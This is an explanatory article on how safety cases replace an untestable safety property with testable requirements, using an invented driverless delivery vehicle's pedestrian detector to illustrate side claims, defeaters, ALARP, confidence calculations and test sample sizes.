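# From Safety Properties to Testable Requirements in Safety Cases: When the Replacement Holds

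## Why a safety case needs requirements

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railway signalling, aircraft, offshore oil platforms and medical devices. Engineers use the same method to argue for other critical properties, such as security or availability, and call the result an assurance case.

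Safety cases originated in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a "structured safety case" in the 1970s had to contain an explicit argument for why the design and the tests together made the system safe, and in the 1990s engineers began to break that argument into separate claims supported by evidence. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which follows a safety-case approach, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their policies for their most capable AI models.

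The developer normally writes the safety case. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a handbook from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), lists the case's readers as the people who will buy, integrate or operate the system, the regulators and auditors who assess it, and the members of the public it may harm. In practice, the most important reader is the duty holder, the person or organisation accountable for the risk, who has to decide whether to accept it. The duty holder makes this decision more than once. The handbook recommends keeping the case current from first concept to retirement, so that people can consult it when they decide to deploy, change or withdraw the system.

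### A delivery vehicle

In an invented example, a driverless vehicle delivers parcels in a town centre, travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h). After its detector reports a pedestrian, the vehicle needs 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². It covers 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m during the reaction time. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a), here 25/6, or about 4.2 m. The vehicle therefore stops in about 6.7 m.

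The detector works from camera images, and its engineers have written down what it must do:

**R1.** The detector must report a pedestrian in the vehicle's path before the vehicle is less than 8 m away from the pedestrian, and may fail to do so in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters.

A report at exactly 8 m leaves the vehicle about 1.3 m to spare.

R1 is a requirement, a checkable statement of what a system or component must do or be. "The detector is safe enough" states a property, something people want to be true of a system whether or not anyone can test for it directly. The engineers can measure R1, but the town council and the people on its streets care about the property.

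### Claims, arguments and evidence

The fullest treatment of how the two connect is *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written at the safety consultancy Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl. It builds a case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false, such as "the detector meets R1". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a log of test encounters. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a claim. Together these form a tree. The top claim is "The vehicle is acceptably safe for deliveries in this town centre", the claims below it are about the detector, the brakes and the maintenance crew, and the branches end in evidence.

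A log of test encounters supports a claim only under conditions that are easy to miss. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the test oracle, which is whatever decides if a test result was correct. In their example, testers have checked the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have changed a little since. They conclude that the check has no value as evidence for the new version unless someone knows more about what changed. The delivery vehicle's oracle is a person who goes through the recordings and marks each point where a pedestrian really was at 8 m. If that person and the detector both overlook a crouching child in a grey coat, the log will contain neither the encounter nor the failure.

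Groups of claims have a similar weak point. Suppose a developer argues that a test campaign was sound because the oracle was sound, the procedure was sound, and the testers ran the software that will ship. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this conclusion also needs the premise that nothing else could have spoiled the campaign. They call a premise that justifies the argument step itself a side claim, and it needs support like any other claim. For the delivery vehicle, the important side claim is that a detector that meets R1 and its companion requirements is safe enough. Bloomfield and colleagues remark that outlines of safety cases often omit side claims for brevity, although a real case must state and justify them. A reader of a summary may therefore see plenty of test results but not the claim that connects them to safety.

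A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim or an argument step. It can rebut a claim by supporting the opposite. For example, a trial in which the detector reported 40 of 10,000 pedestrians too late rebuts the claim that it meets R1. A defeater can also undercut the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. The discovery that every test encounter took place in daylight would do this. The people building a safety case usually want the argument to succeed, and writing defeaters into the case helps correct for that. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the search for defeaters to the search for hazards in the system, because both need to be deliberate and recorded.

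### Hazard, risk and what counts as tolerable

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard as something that can cause harm, and a risk as the likelihood that the hazard will cause that harm, together with a measure of how bad the harm would be. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. A loaded vehicle moving among pedestrians is a hazard at any speed, but its risk depends on how often it hits someone and how hard.

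The SCSC glossary defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A safe system may therefore still carry some risk, and somebody has to decide how much. British practice sorts risks into three bands, which *What is ALARP?*, a guide from the software vendor BowTiePro, presents as a triangle. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, those in the middle are conditionally tolerable, and those at the bottom are small enough to count as insignificant. A delivery vehicle that killed a pedestrian every month would fall in the top band however cheap its deliveries were, while one that occasionally bruised someone's shin might fall in the middle.

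The condition is that the risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk is ALARP when any further reduction would come at a cost grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An ordinary cost-benefit rule requires a company to adopt a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs, but ALARP requires it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, so a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. HSE's examples of the extremes are spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, which is plainly disproportionate, and spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which plainly is not. Most decisions fall somewhere between. If a second camera costing £300 would halve the detector's late reports, the vehicle's maker would have to fit it or show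 that the price was grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided.

HSE inspectors can usually settle such matters by looking at established good practice. A new technology may have no applicable good practice, and then the parties have to compare risk with sacrifice from first principles. HSE also acknowledges that ALARP does not mean zero risk, and that some harm will occur even where every duty holder has complied with the law.

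### Why nobody can test "acceptably safe"

If an acceptably safe vehicle may sometimes injure a person, the top claim is hard to test, because a single injury does not refute it and a month without injuries does not establish it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and their co-authors say that top claims such as "the system is adequately safe" are too vague, or that evidence neither supports nor refutes them directly. Both complaints apply here. Whether a vehicle is "acceptably" safe depends on a judgement about which risks people should bear and what it is reasonable to spend on reducing them, which no instrument on the vehicle measures.

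A numerical limit would make the claim precise, but testing still couldn't practically establish it. Suppose the authorities tolerated at most one serious injury in 10 million encounters. To be 95% confident that an event happens no more often than once in N trials, one needs about 3N trials in which it never happens, assuming the trials are independent and represent real use. Here, that means about 30 million encounters without a serious injury. A vehicle that meets a hundred pedestrians a day would need more than 800 years, and a fleet of 800 would need about a year. The tests would also expose real pedestrians to a vehicle whose safety was still unknown, and after any software update, it would be unclear whether the earlier encounters still counted. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise conclude that millions of miles of road testing would be impracticable because of cost and time.

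R1 is easier to test. By the same arithmetic, about 30,000 encounters without a late report would support it at the same confidence, and one vehicle would take 300 days to complete them. Because a late report harms nobody by itself, the engineers can stage the encounters on a closed track with dummies.

A component's safety also depends on the system around it. The detector only produces reports, and any injury would come from a moving vehicle, whose brakes, speed and surroundings all play a part. Observing the detector alone therefore could not show whether it was "safe enough". Requirements are also useful long before any test, because an engineer can choose a lens to meet "report before 8 m" but can do very little with "be safe".

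Calling a sentence a requirement does not make it checkable, however. Bloomfield and colleagues offer sample requirements for an autonomous system. One requires the system to limit the risk of injury or death to people not involved in its operation, and its acceptance criterion is a demonstration that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. That criterion depends on the same judgement that made the top claim untestable. Another requires the system to provide information in time for a response. Engineers can put figures on this one once they have worked out how long a response takes, and for the delivery vehicle the result is roughly R1. Bloomfield and colleagues present their samples as high-level statements that engineers must break down further where they can, and warn that this may be difficult.

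Regulators of driverless vehicles have run into the same limits. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN regulation requires makers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. Neither phrase describes a test that someone could run. According to a GlobalAutoRegs record of the forum's March session, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The EU's type-approval rules for automated driving, published on EUR-Lex, keep performance requirements and tests but add a duty to document freedom from unreasonable risk, and they give the complexity of the systems as the reason. Under both sets of rules, a maker therefore has to explain why passing the tests is enough,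 in addition to passing them.

### Two different checks

Engineers divide the work of checking in two. Verification checks that the requirements are met. Validation checks that they are the right requirements. Driving the vehicle at dummies thirty thousand times and counting the late reports is verification of R1. Working out that the vehicle needs 6.7 m to stop, and that 8 m is therefore far enough, belongs to validation, and no quantity of detector tests could replace it: had the engineers written 5 m by mistake, a detector could pass every test and the vehicle would still run into people. (Machine-learning engineers use "validation set" for data held back from training to check a model's performance. In the sense used here, that is closer to verification.)

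Validation also has to address the rate of late reports that R1 allows. At a hundred encounters a day per vehicle, a fleet of one hundred vehicles has 10,000 encounters daily, and so could produce a late report every day without breaching the requirement. Many of those would end harmlessly, because the pedestrian steps aside or the report arrives at 7.5 m rather than 8 m. Judging whether the rest are tolerable requires information about injuries, which the detector's test log doesn't contain.

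Suppose the detector meets R1 and companion requirements covering cyclists, false alarms and a dirty lens. Bloomfield, Fletcher and their co-authors say it is then safe enough if the requirements, taken as a set, are well-defined, complete and valid.

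## How a claim about a property is replaced by a claim about requirements

In a safety case for the delivery vehicle, that reasoning takes the form of three claims:

**C1.** The detector is safe enough for deliveries in this town centre.

**C2.** The detector meets R1 and its companion requirements.

**SC1.** Any detector that meets R1 and its companion requirements, on this vehicle and in this town centre, is safe enough.

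The labels come from Bloomfield and colleagues, who state the pattern in general form. C1 is the claim that an object has a property P, C2 is the claim that it meets a set of requirements R, and the side claim SC1 justifies the move from C2 to C1. Tests and inspections of the detector support C2. SC1 is supported by three further claims, that the requirements are well-defined (clear and checkable), complete (with nothing left out) and valid (the right things to require).

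The object can be a component or a whole system, and the property can be security instead of safety, with different claims underneath. Bloomfield and colleagues use the same pattern at the top of their case for an autonomous vehicle, where they also split C2 into a claim that the system meets its requirements on the day it enters service and a claim that it will go on meeting them. A software update can make C2 false, while SC1 can become false without any change to the detector, for instance if the company moves the vehicle to a steeper street.

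Older ways of certifying a product need the same side claim but leave it unstated. When a regulator requires only conformance to a detailed standard, the committee that wrote it has in effect vouched that following it is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Aviation rules treat software developed to its strictest level as suitable where the tolerable failure rate is one in a billion, usually per hour of operation. Under outcome-based rules, like those for driverless vehicles, the maker must argue for SC1.

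### Substitution and concretion

The pattern is one of a small set of standard argument steps, called blocks, which Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* by analysing the structure of real cases. The 2021 templates use five blocks: decomposition, which divides a claim into parts; substitution; concretion; calculation or proof; and evidence incorporation, which attaches evidence to a claim. Having few kinds of block makes a case easier to review, because each kind has its own typical weakness.

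The move from C2 to C1 is a substitution, which Bloomfield and Rushby explain as an argument that property A of one description of a system ensures property B of another description. Often only the description or only the property changes. When only the description changes, the engineer has to show that the two descriptions match. For example, an engineer who argues that a program is correct in outline because it is correct in detail has to show that the outline matches the detail. When only the property changes, the engineer needs a theory that links the two properties. C1 and C2 concern different properties of the same detector, so SC1 needs such a theory. For R1, the stopping-distance calculation is a large part of that theory.

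Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning. For example, the limit of one serious injury in 10 million encounters gave a precise meaning to "acceptably safe". That limit is a decision about what to accept, so residents could object that it is too lax, but no experiment could show it to be false. The claim that a detector meeting R1 will keep injuries below that rate is a prediction, which a series of collisions could refute. In the cases Bloomfield and Rushby describe, concretions are usually near the top, with substitutions below them and evidence at the bottom.

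The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples of concretion replaces "the system shall be correct" with "the system shall satisfy its high-level requirements", which closely resembles C1 and C2. It can pass as a concretion because engineers often use "correct" to mean just that. But "safe" doesn't mean "meets its requirements", and a team that treated it that way would be defining safety as whatever its tests check. Bloomfield and colleagues come close to this at the top of their own case, where they define "acceptably safe" as having met all safety-related requirements well enough for the duty holders to sign off. They add that this typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. Without that addition, the top claim would follow from the requirements by definition, and the side claim would be unnecessary.

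### The same step in Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety cases use a different graphical language, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) shows the usual layout, in which rectangles hold the claims and a parallelogram between them holds the strategy (how the lower claims support the upper one). For the detector, C1 would go in the top rectangle, "argue from a sufficient set of requirements" in the parallelogram, and C2 in a rectangle underneath.

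The team can attach SC1 to the strategy as a justification, a sentence that explains why the step is acceptable, or draw it as a second rectangle next to C2, with its own supporting claims and evidence. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, confidence in the conclusion depends on the justification as well as on the premises. A one-sentence justification may therefore matter as much as all the test results under C2, which is a good reason to give SC1 its own rectangle.

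GSN also has context nodes for background such as the operating conditions, but SC1 should not go in one. Graydon and Holloway point out that in GSN "context is not a proposition", and only a proposition can be supported or refuted.

### What the side claim has to guarantee

Bloomfield and Rushby write W for the side claim (it acts as a warrant), S for the subclaim and C for the parent claim. They require that

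W ⊃ (S ⊃ C), or equivalently W ∧ S ⊃ C,

where ⊃ means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". Both formulas are false in exactly one situation, when W and S are true and C is false. A reviewer can therefore check the step by looking for that situation. Here it would be a detector that meets all its requirements and is not safe enough, although SC1 is true. SC1 rules this out by its wording, so the argument is logically valid. Whether anyone should believe SC1 is a separate matter. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument sound only if it is logically valid and its steps and evidence are also good enough to accept.

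A step can easily fall short of this standard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the claim that a company would take a dangerous AI system out of service within a week of a new kind of cyber attack. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. These add up to seven days only if each stage begins as soon as the previous one ends, so the side claim has to include that condition. If the revision team starts two days late because of a weekend, all three subclaims can be true and the shutdown can still take nine days.

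The word "any" in SC1 also matters. Suppose the team had written "if this detector meets the requirements, it is safe enough". That sentence, read as a formula with ⊃, is true of every detector that fails the requirements, because an "if … then" statement with a false first part counts as true. The general wording avoids this oddity and lets the team examine SC1 before it has built a detector, while the requirements are still easy to change.

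### Why one direction is enough

Bloomfield and colleagues say that SC1 justifies the *equivalence* of C1 and C2. Taken literally, this means that a detector is safe enough if and only if it meets the requirements. The word probably comes from their definition of substitution, which turns a claim about one object into a claim about "an equivalent object". Elsewhere in the templates, they argue only that meeting the requirements ensures safety.

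For the safety argument, meeting R1 has to be sufficient for safety but doesn't have to be necessary. Suppose a detector always reports pedestrians at 7.5 m. The vehicle stops in 6.7 m, so nobody gets hurt, but the detector fails R1. If the company accepts only detectors that meet R1, it will reject this safe detector, but it won't accept a dangerous one, provided SC1 is true.

The opposite mistake is much worse. If the engineers had written 5 m instead of 8 m, every safe detector would meet the requirement, but so would some dangerous ones.

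Rejecting a safe system has drawbacks, though. The maker may have to buy a better camera that prevents no injuries. If the project is cancelled as a result, the town may keep its human-driven vans, which could be more dangerous than the vehicle it rejected. Bloomfield and colleagues list "necessary" and "feasible" among the qualities of good requirements, which discourages engineers from demanding more than safety needs. Without some such limit, engineers could easily achieve sufficiency by requiring that the vehicle never move, since it would then not run anyone over.

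When the requirements are sufficient but not necessary, a failed test removes one argument that the detector is safe, but does not prove that it is dangerous. The duty holder still has good reason to keep the vehicle off the road, since nobody has shown it to be safe. But an accident investigator could not conclude from the failed test that the detector caused a collision.

### From a measured claim to a useful one

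The engineers do not observe C2 directly either. They have to argue from a log of staged encounters to the requirement. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends two steps for this part of a case. The *measured claim* states what the evidence is, the *useful claim* states what it means, and a substitution connects them.

In aircraft software, for example, engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and record which parts of the program the tests exercised. A demanding measure of this is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the rule "brake if a pedestrian is ahead and the vehicle is moving", three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

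The measured claim is that the requirements-based tests achieved MC/DC coverage. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that the programmers disabled but left in place. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain that such code is hazardous because a fault may make it reachable, with unpredictable results. The measured claim supports the useful one because if tests written only from the requirements have exercised every part of the program, every part is reachable.

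This step also has a side claim, which is that the engineers measured coverage on the executable code. If they measured it on the source code, they may have missed instructions that the compiler added. Bloomfield and Rushby set confidence in the side claim to 1 if the measurement was on executable code and 0 if it wasn't.

Accurate measurements can still lead to a bad conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald instead recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes, such as the engines. The count covered only planes that had come back, so it showed where a plane could take damage and survive. Most planes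 with heavy engine damage had not returned.

For the delivery vehicle, the measured claim might be "the detector made no late report in 30,000 staged encounters". To infer C2 from this result, the team has to argue that dummies on a closed track adequately represent pedestrians in town. It then needs SC1 to infer C1 from C2. More realistic dummies would strengthen the argument for C2 but would not support SC1.

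### Has the doubt only moved?

A sceptic could say that this achieves very little, because anyone can make a step logically valid by adding the premise "if S, then C". Before the team wrote down SC1, it was unsure whether meeting the requirements made the detector safe. Now it is certain that the step is valid, but just as unsure of SC1.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the distinction between side claims and other subclaims is "methodological rather than logical". They keep it because the conditions attached to a step are often the main source of remaining doubt, and people examine these conditions better when they are written down. In their earlier report, they say that if a step merely suggests its conclusion, it contains an anonymous doubt. Once the doubt is named, someone can be assigned to investigate it.

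In an example borrowed from a tutorial by Holloway, a teenager named Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants to know that Tim is a safe driver. The tutorial argues that he is on four grounds: Tim has met the legal requirements for driving, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. The father could check all four and feel reassured. But if someone also writes down the general rule, "any young man who meets these four conditions is a safe driver", the father may start to wonder about night driving, or about a car full of friends.

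Bloomfield and Rushby want specialists, rather than the father, to support that side claim. The specialists would develop a theory of young men's driving safety, using accident statistics and known risk factors, and have it reviewed separately. The argument about Tim would then cite the theory and show that it applies to him. This moves the doubt again, but to people equipped to deal with it, and other parents can use the same theory.

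The reply to the sceptic is good only if somebody does this work. If a team just records SC1 as an assumption and goes back to testing the detector, its case looks more rigorous, but there is no better reason to believe it.

Splitting SC1 into well-defined, complete and valid is itself an argument step, so it needs a reason why those three conditions are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that requirements can be valid but incomplete, or well-defined but not valid, which shows that no single condition is enough but leaves open whether the three together are. Much of the support for thinking they are comes from how the conditions are defined, since a valid set, in their sense, covers the behaviour needed to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The hard part is then to show that a particular set of requirements fits the definitions, and the process stops there, with human judgement.

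### Defeaters aimed at the side claim

One way to test SC1 is to look for defeaters, which are reasons it might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording them. It derives 16 criteria for good documentation from a review of 46 papers and groups them under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. It also reports that several defeaters in the literature were too general to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work."

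The main example is a drone that detects other aircraft by combining radar, optical sensors and radio position signals. The safety argument relied on the assumption that the sensors would be more reliable together than alone. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors, that the proposed fix is not available on all airframes, and that some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

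Both of the cards that Gohar and colleagues print challenge ordinary claims about a system, but the form works for a side claim too. Here is an invented card for SC1:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Challenges SC1. With a full load of parcels, the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². |
| Why? | Stopping then takes 2.5 m + 25/4 m, or about 8.8 m. A detector can report at 8 m, as R1 requires, and the vehicle still hits the pedestrian. |
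| Who? | A brake engineer who was not on the detector team. |
| When? | Mostly in the morning, before the first deliveries. |
| Where? | Brakes and speed control, on any level street in the delivery area. |
| How? | Limit a fully loaded vehicle to 4.5 m/s, which brings the stopping distance down to about 7.3 m. Remaining risk: staff overload the vehicle. |

The card gives no reason to doubt C2, and the detector may have passed every test. If the brake engineer is right, SC1 is false, and C1 loses its support.

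In Bloomfield and Rushby's logic, when W and S do not guarantee C, some missing claim M would complete the argument, so that W ∧ M ∧ S ⊃ C. Here, M is "the vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² or more under any load". The brake engineer has found that M is false, so the team has to change either the vehicle or the requirement. The argument for C1 is unfinished until the team has dealt with the defeater or shown that the remaining risk is negligible.

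The evidence for the cards is still thin. Gohar and colleagues made them for a few systems and published a dozen more in an open repository, but leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many weak challenges, answers them all and leaves out the serious ones. For example, a detector team could easily write ten cards about dirty lenses and none about whether 8 m is the right distance.

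### Putting numbers on the step

Some defeaters leave a degree of doubt that nobody can remove. Bloomfield and Rushby express what remains as a subjective probability, meaning how strongly the assessors believe a claim. (This is a different quantity from the 95% statistical confidence that 30,000 clean encounters would give, although the test result would influence the assessors.) Suppose they have confidence 0.95 in C2 and 0.80 in SC1. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways to calculate confidence in C1:

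- **Product:** 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.
- **Sum of doubts:** the doubts are 0.05 and 0.20, so confidence is 1 − (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.75.

The product is exact if C2 and SC1 are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change anyone's belief in the other. Bloomfield and Rushby also defend the product by arguing that, in a sound case, assessors judge each claim assuming the rest of the case is true, so the assessors' 0.95 is already "confidence in C2, given SC1".

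Adding the doubts does not require the two claims to be independent. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false. It equals that sum when the claims are never false together, so 0.75 is the worst case.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect reasonable estimates to fall between the two results, but the true figure can be higher than the product. If one careless team both wrote the requirements and ran the tests, the two claims might tend to be false together. Confidence that both are true could then be as high as 0.80.

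These figures all describe confidence that C2 and SC1 are both true, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as confidence in C1. The probability that the detector is safe may be greater, because a detector can fail R1 and still be safe, like the one that reports at 7.5 m.

The calculation is more useful for deciding where to focus effort. If further testing raised confidence in C2 from 0.95 to 0.99, the product would rise from 0.76 to 0.79. If work on the requirements instead raised confidence in SC1 from 0.80 to 0.95, the product would rise to 0.90. With confidence in SC1 still at 0.80, even perfect evidence that the detector meets its requirements could not raise the product above 0.80.

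In larger arguments, both formulas give very low values. Suppose every step has three subclaims and a side claim, and the assessors have 0.99 confidence in each claim at the bottom level. After four levels, the product is 0.07 and the sum of doubts gives zero. The two formulas can also disagree widely when confidence is low. For the one-week shutdown of the AI system, assessors had 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in the three subclaims. The product is about 22%, while the sum of doubts again gives zero.

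In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two formulas for general use for such reasons. For a step with a single subclaim, they still multiply by confidence in the side claim, and they allow another factor for how strongly the subclaim supports the conclusion. The detector's figure stays at 0.76 if that factor is 1 and falls to 0.72 if it is 0.95.

Graydon and Holloway have a more basic objection to such calculations. They examined 12 published methods for quantifying confidence and altered the inventors' own examples. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, all 12 methods could produce implausible results. In one example, the argument for a system's safety was that its developers had eliminated every hazard on a list, with a side claim that the list was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety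 fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would behave differently. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters, and no reviewer would accept a side claim held at 0.01%. With the side claim at 85%, their method gives 76.5% for the same example. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the arithmetic, but it does less to address another worry they attribute to Graydon and Holloway, that numbers give a false sense of precision. The 0.80 for SC1 is somebody's judgement, and multiplying it by 0.95 does not make it better founded. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. They recommend using the figures to compare arguments and allocate effort, as a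 supplement to the logical review.

The choice of formula also matters within SC1, which depends on three conditions. Suppose assessors have confidence 0.99 that the requirements are well-defined, 0.99 that they are complete and only 0.10 that they are valid. SC1 needs all three conditions to hold, so the product, about 0.10, is a better guide than the average, 0.69, which might look tolerable. By the same calculation, confidence of 0.80 in SC1 requires confidence of about 0.93 in each condition.

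## Well-defined requirements: what makes a requirement testable

Testers can't check the requirement "the detector must detect pedestrians reliably" because it doesn't define "reliably". One engineer might call a detector reliable if it finds 99 pedestrians in 100, while another might insist on 9,999 in 10,000. The people who write a requirement, test against it and rely on it have to agree on what meeting it means before anyone can ask whether meeting it makes the vehicle safe.

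Bloomfield and colleagues list twelve qualities of good requirements: prioritised, unambiguous, verifiable, complete, consistent, modifiable, traceable, feasible, necessary, accurate, unitary (each deals with one issue) and up to date. Some of these apply to a single requirement and others to a whole set. The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has separate clauses on individual requirements, sets of requirements and the language to write them in. The distinction helps reviewers, who can find an ambiguity in R1 by reading it alone but have to compare it with the other requirements to find a contradiction. They need to check feasibility both ways, because a small onboard computer might manage each requirement alone but not all of them at once.

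### What each quality does for the argument

Bloomfield and colleagues put all twelve qualities under the side claim SC1, but only some of them can make SC1 false.

An ambiguous requirement can undermine the safety argument. R1 specifies "8 m away" but not which part of the vehicle to measure from. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 m behind the front bumper and the testers measure from the camera. A detector that reports at exactly 8 m passes, but the bumper is then only 6.5 m from the pedestrian, and the vehicle needs 6.7 m to stop. So C2 is true on the testers' reading, but SC1 is false. The safety team measured from the bumper, and on that reading SC1 is true but this detector fails C2. Each team is right about its own claim, but the two claims can't be combined into one argument because R1 means something different in each.

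Out-of-date, missing or inaccurate requirements can also make SC1 false. Requirements can become out of date when, for instance, the town allows electric scooters on its pavements. Missing and inaccurate requirements overlap with the separate conditions of completeness and validity.

Contradictory requirements make SC1 vacuously true. Suppose one companion requirement is to report a person within 0.2 s of their coming into view, and another is to report only after the detector has seen the person in ten successive images, which takes about 0.5 s at 20 images per second. No detector can meet both, so there can be no dangerous detector that meets both, which is what it would take to make SC1 false. An infeasible requirement, such as never missing anyone, has the same effect. In practice, a company with a deadline will waive one of the requirements, and SC1 does not cover a detector that meets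 all but one. Bloomfield and colleagues note that projects often list such waivers with a justification of why safety does not suffer. The safety case then relies on that justification instead of SC1.

Verifiability matters to C2 instead. An untestable requirement might be sufficient for safety, but nobody could show that the detector meets it. No test can completely guarantee the behaviour of a learned component, so Bloomfield and colleagues recommend stating a threshold of acceptability, such as the 1 in 10,000 in R1.

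The remaining qualities mostly save labour. When a unitary requirement fails, engineers know what to fix, and including only necessary requirements avoids wasting money. Traceability links a requirement up to the need behind it and down to the design and test cases. If the brake team changes the deceleration from 3 m/s², engineers can use a good trace to see that they need to recheck the 8 m figure. Without a trace, SC1 could become false without anyone noticing.

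### From "detect pedestrians reliably" to R1

Engineers have to specify a distance before they can replace "reliably" with a percentage. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) models a camera system that spots other aircraft, and its probability of detection depends strongly on range because a distant aircraft fills fewer pixels. A pedestrian detector might likewise be almost perfect at 5 m and poor at 30 m. The engineers use the stopping distance to set the required distance at 8 m from the front bumper.

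Next, the engineers have to define who counts as a pedestrian. A narrow definition, such as "an upright person on foot", would make the test easier by excluding wheelchair users and anyone who has fallen over. But people lying in the road are the least able to step aside, so the engineers include everyone who is not riding a cycle or sitting in a vehicle. They define the vehicle's path as the strip it will sweep at its current steering angle, plus half a metre on each side.

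An encounter begins when a person is in that path, visible to the camera and more than 8 m away. This excludes someone who steps out from behind a parked van 4 m away. No detector could have reported that person at 8 m, so including such cases would make R1 infeasible. Because R1 does not protect these people, another requirement must, perhaps a lower speed beside parked vehicles. A group that crosses together counts as one encounter, since five people side by side in the same light are not five independent tests.

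The term "report" also needs a definition. The vehicle moves 0.25 m between images, and a detection that flickers on in one image and off in the next may never reach the brakes. The engineers therefore count only a message that the brake controller will act on and that places the person within 1 m of their true position. An encounter is a failure if there is no such message by the time the bumper is 8 m from the person, even if the vehicle later stops in time.

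The operating conditions come last. Engineers call the description of where and when an automated vehicle may drive its operational design domain. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies and report that this description belongs in the requirements specification. With it, the requirement reads:

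The full requirement, R1, applies when the vehicle is on the listed streets at up to 5 m/s, by day or under street lighting, and without snow. Under these conditions, the detector must send the brakes a message giving the location of any person in the vehicle's path before the front bumper is less than 8 m from that person. It may fail in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters.

One gap remains, because a rate depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of encounters, and the detector reports 1 in 100 of them late but everyone else on time. Its overall rate of late reports is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which meets R1. Learned detectors tend towards this pattern. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), statistical learning gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones. The engineers could set a limit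 for each group as well as an overall one.

### How many encounters a test needs

The figure of about 30,000 clean encounters for R1 comes from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the detector reports late in any one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a late report is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most p, the testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

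(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The exact answer is 29,956 for R1's limit of 1 in 10,000 and 2,995 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The looser limit would shorten one vehicle's campaign from 300 days to 30, but a fleet of a hundred vehicles could then produce ten late reports a day instead of one. The 95% describes the test, not the detector, and means that a detector worse than the limit would pass the campaign less than one time in twenty.

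Good detectors often fail this test too. A detector with a true late-report rate of 1 in 20,000, half what R1 allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a late report. To pass nine times in ten, a detector needs a true rate of about 1 in 284,000. The team can allow one late report, but then it needs about 47,400 encounters, and it has to choose this plan before it starts. A team that extends the campaign whenever it sees a late report will pass bad detectors more than 5% of the time.

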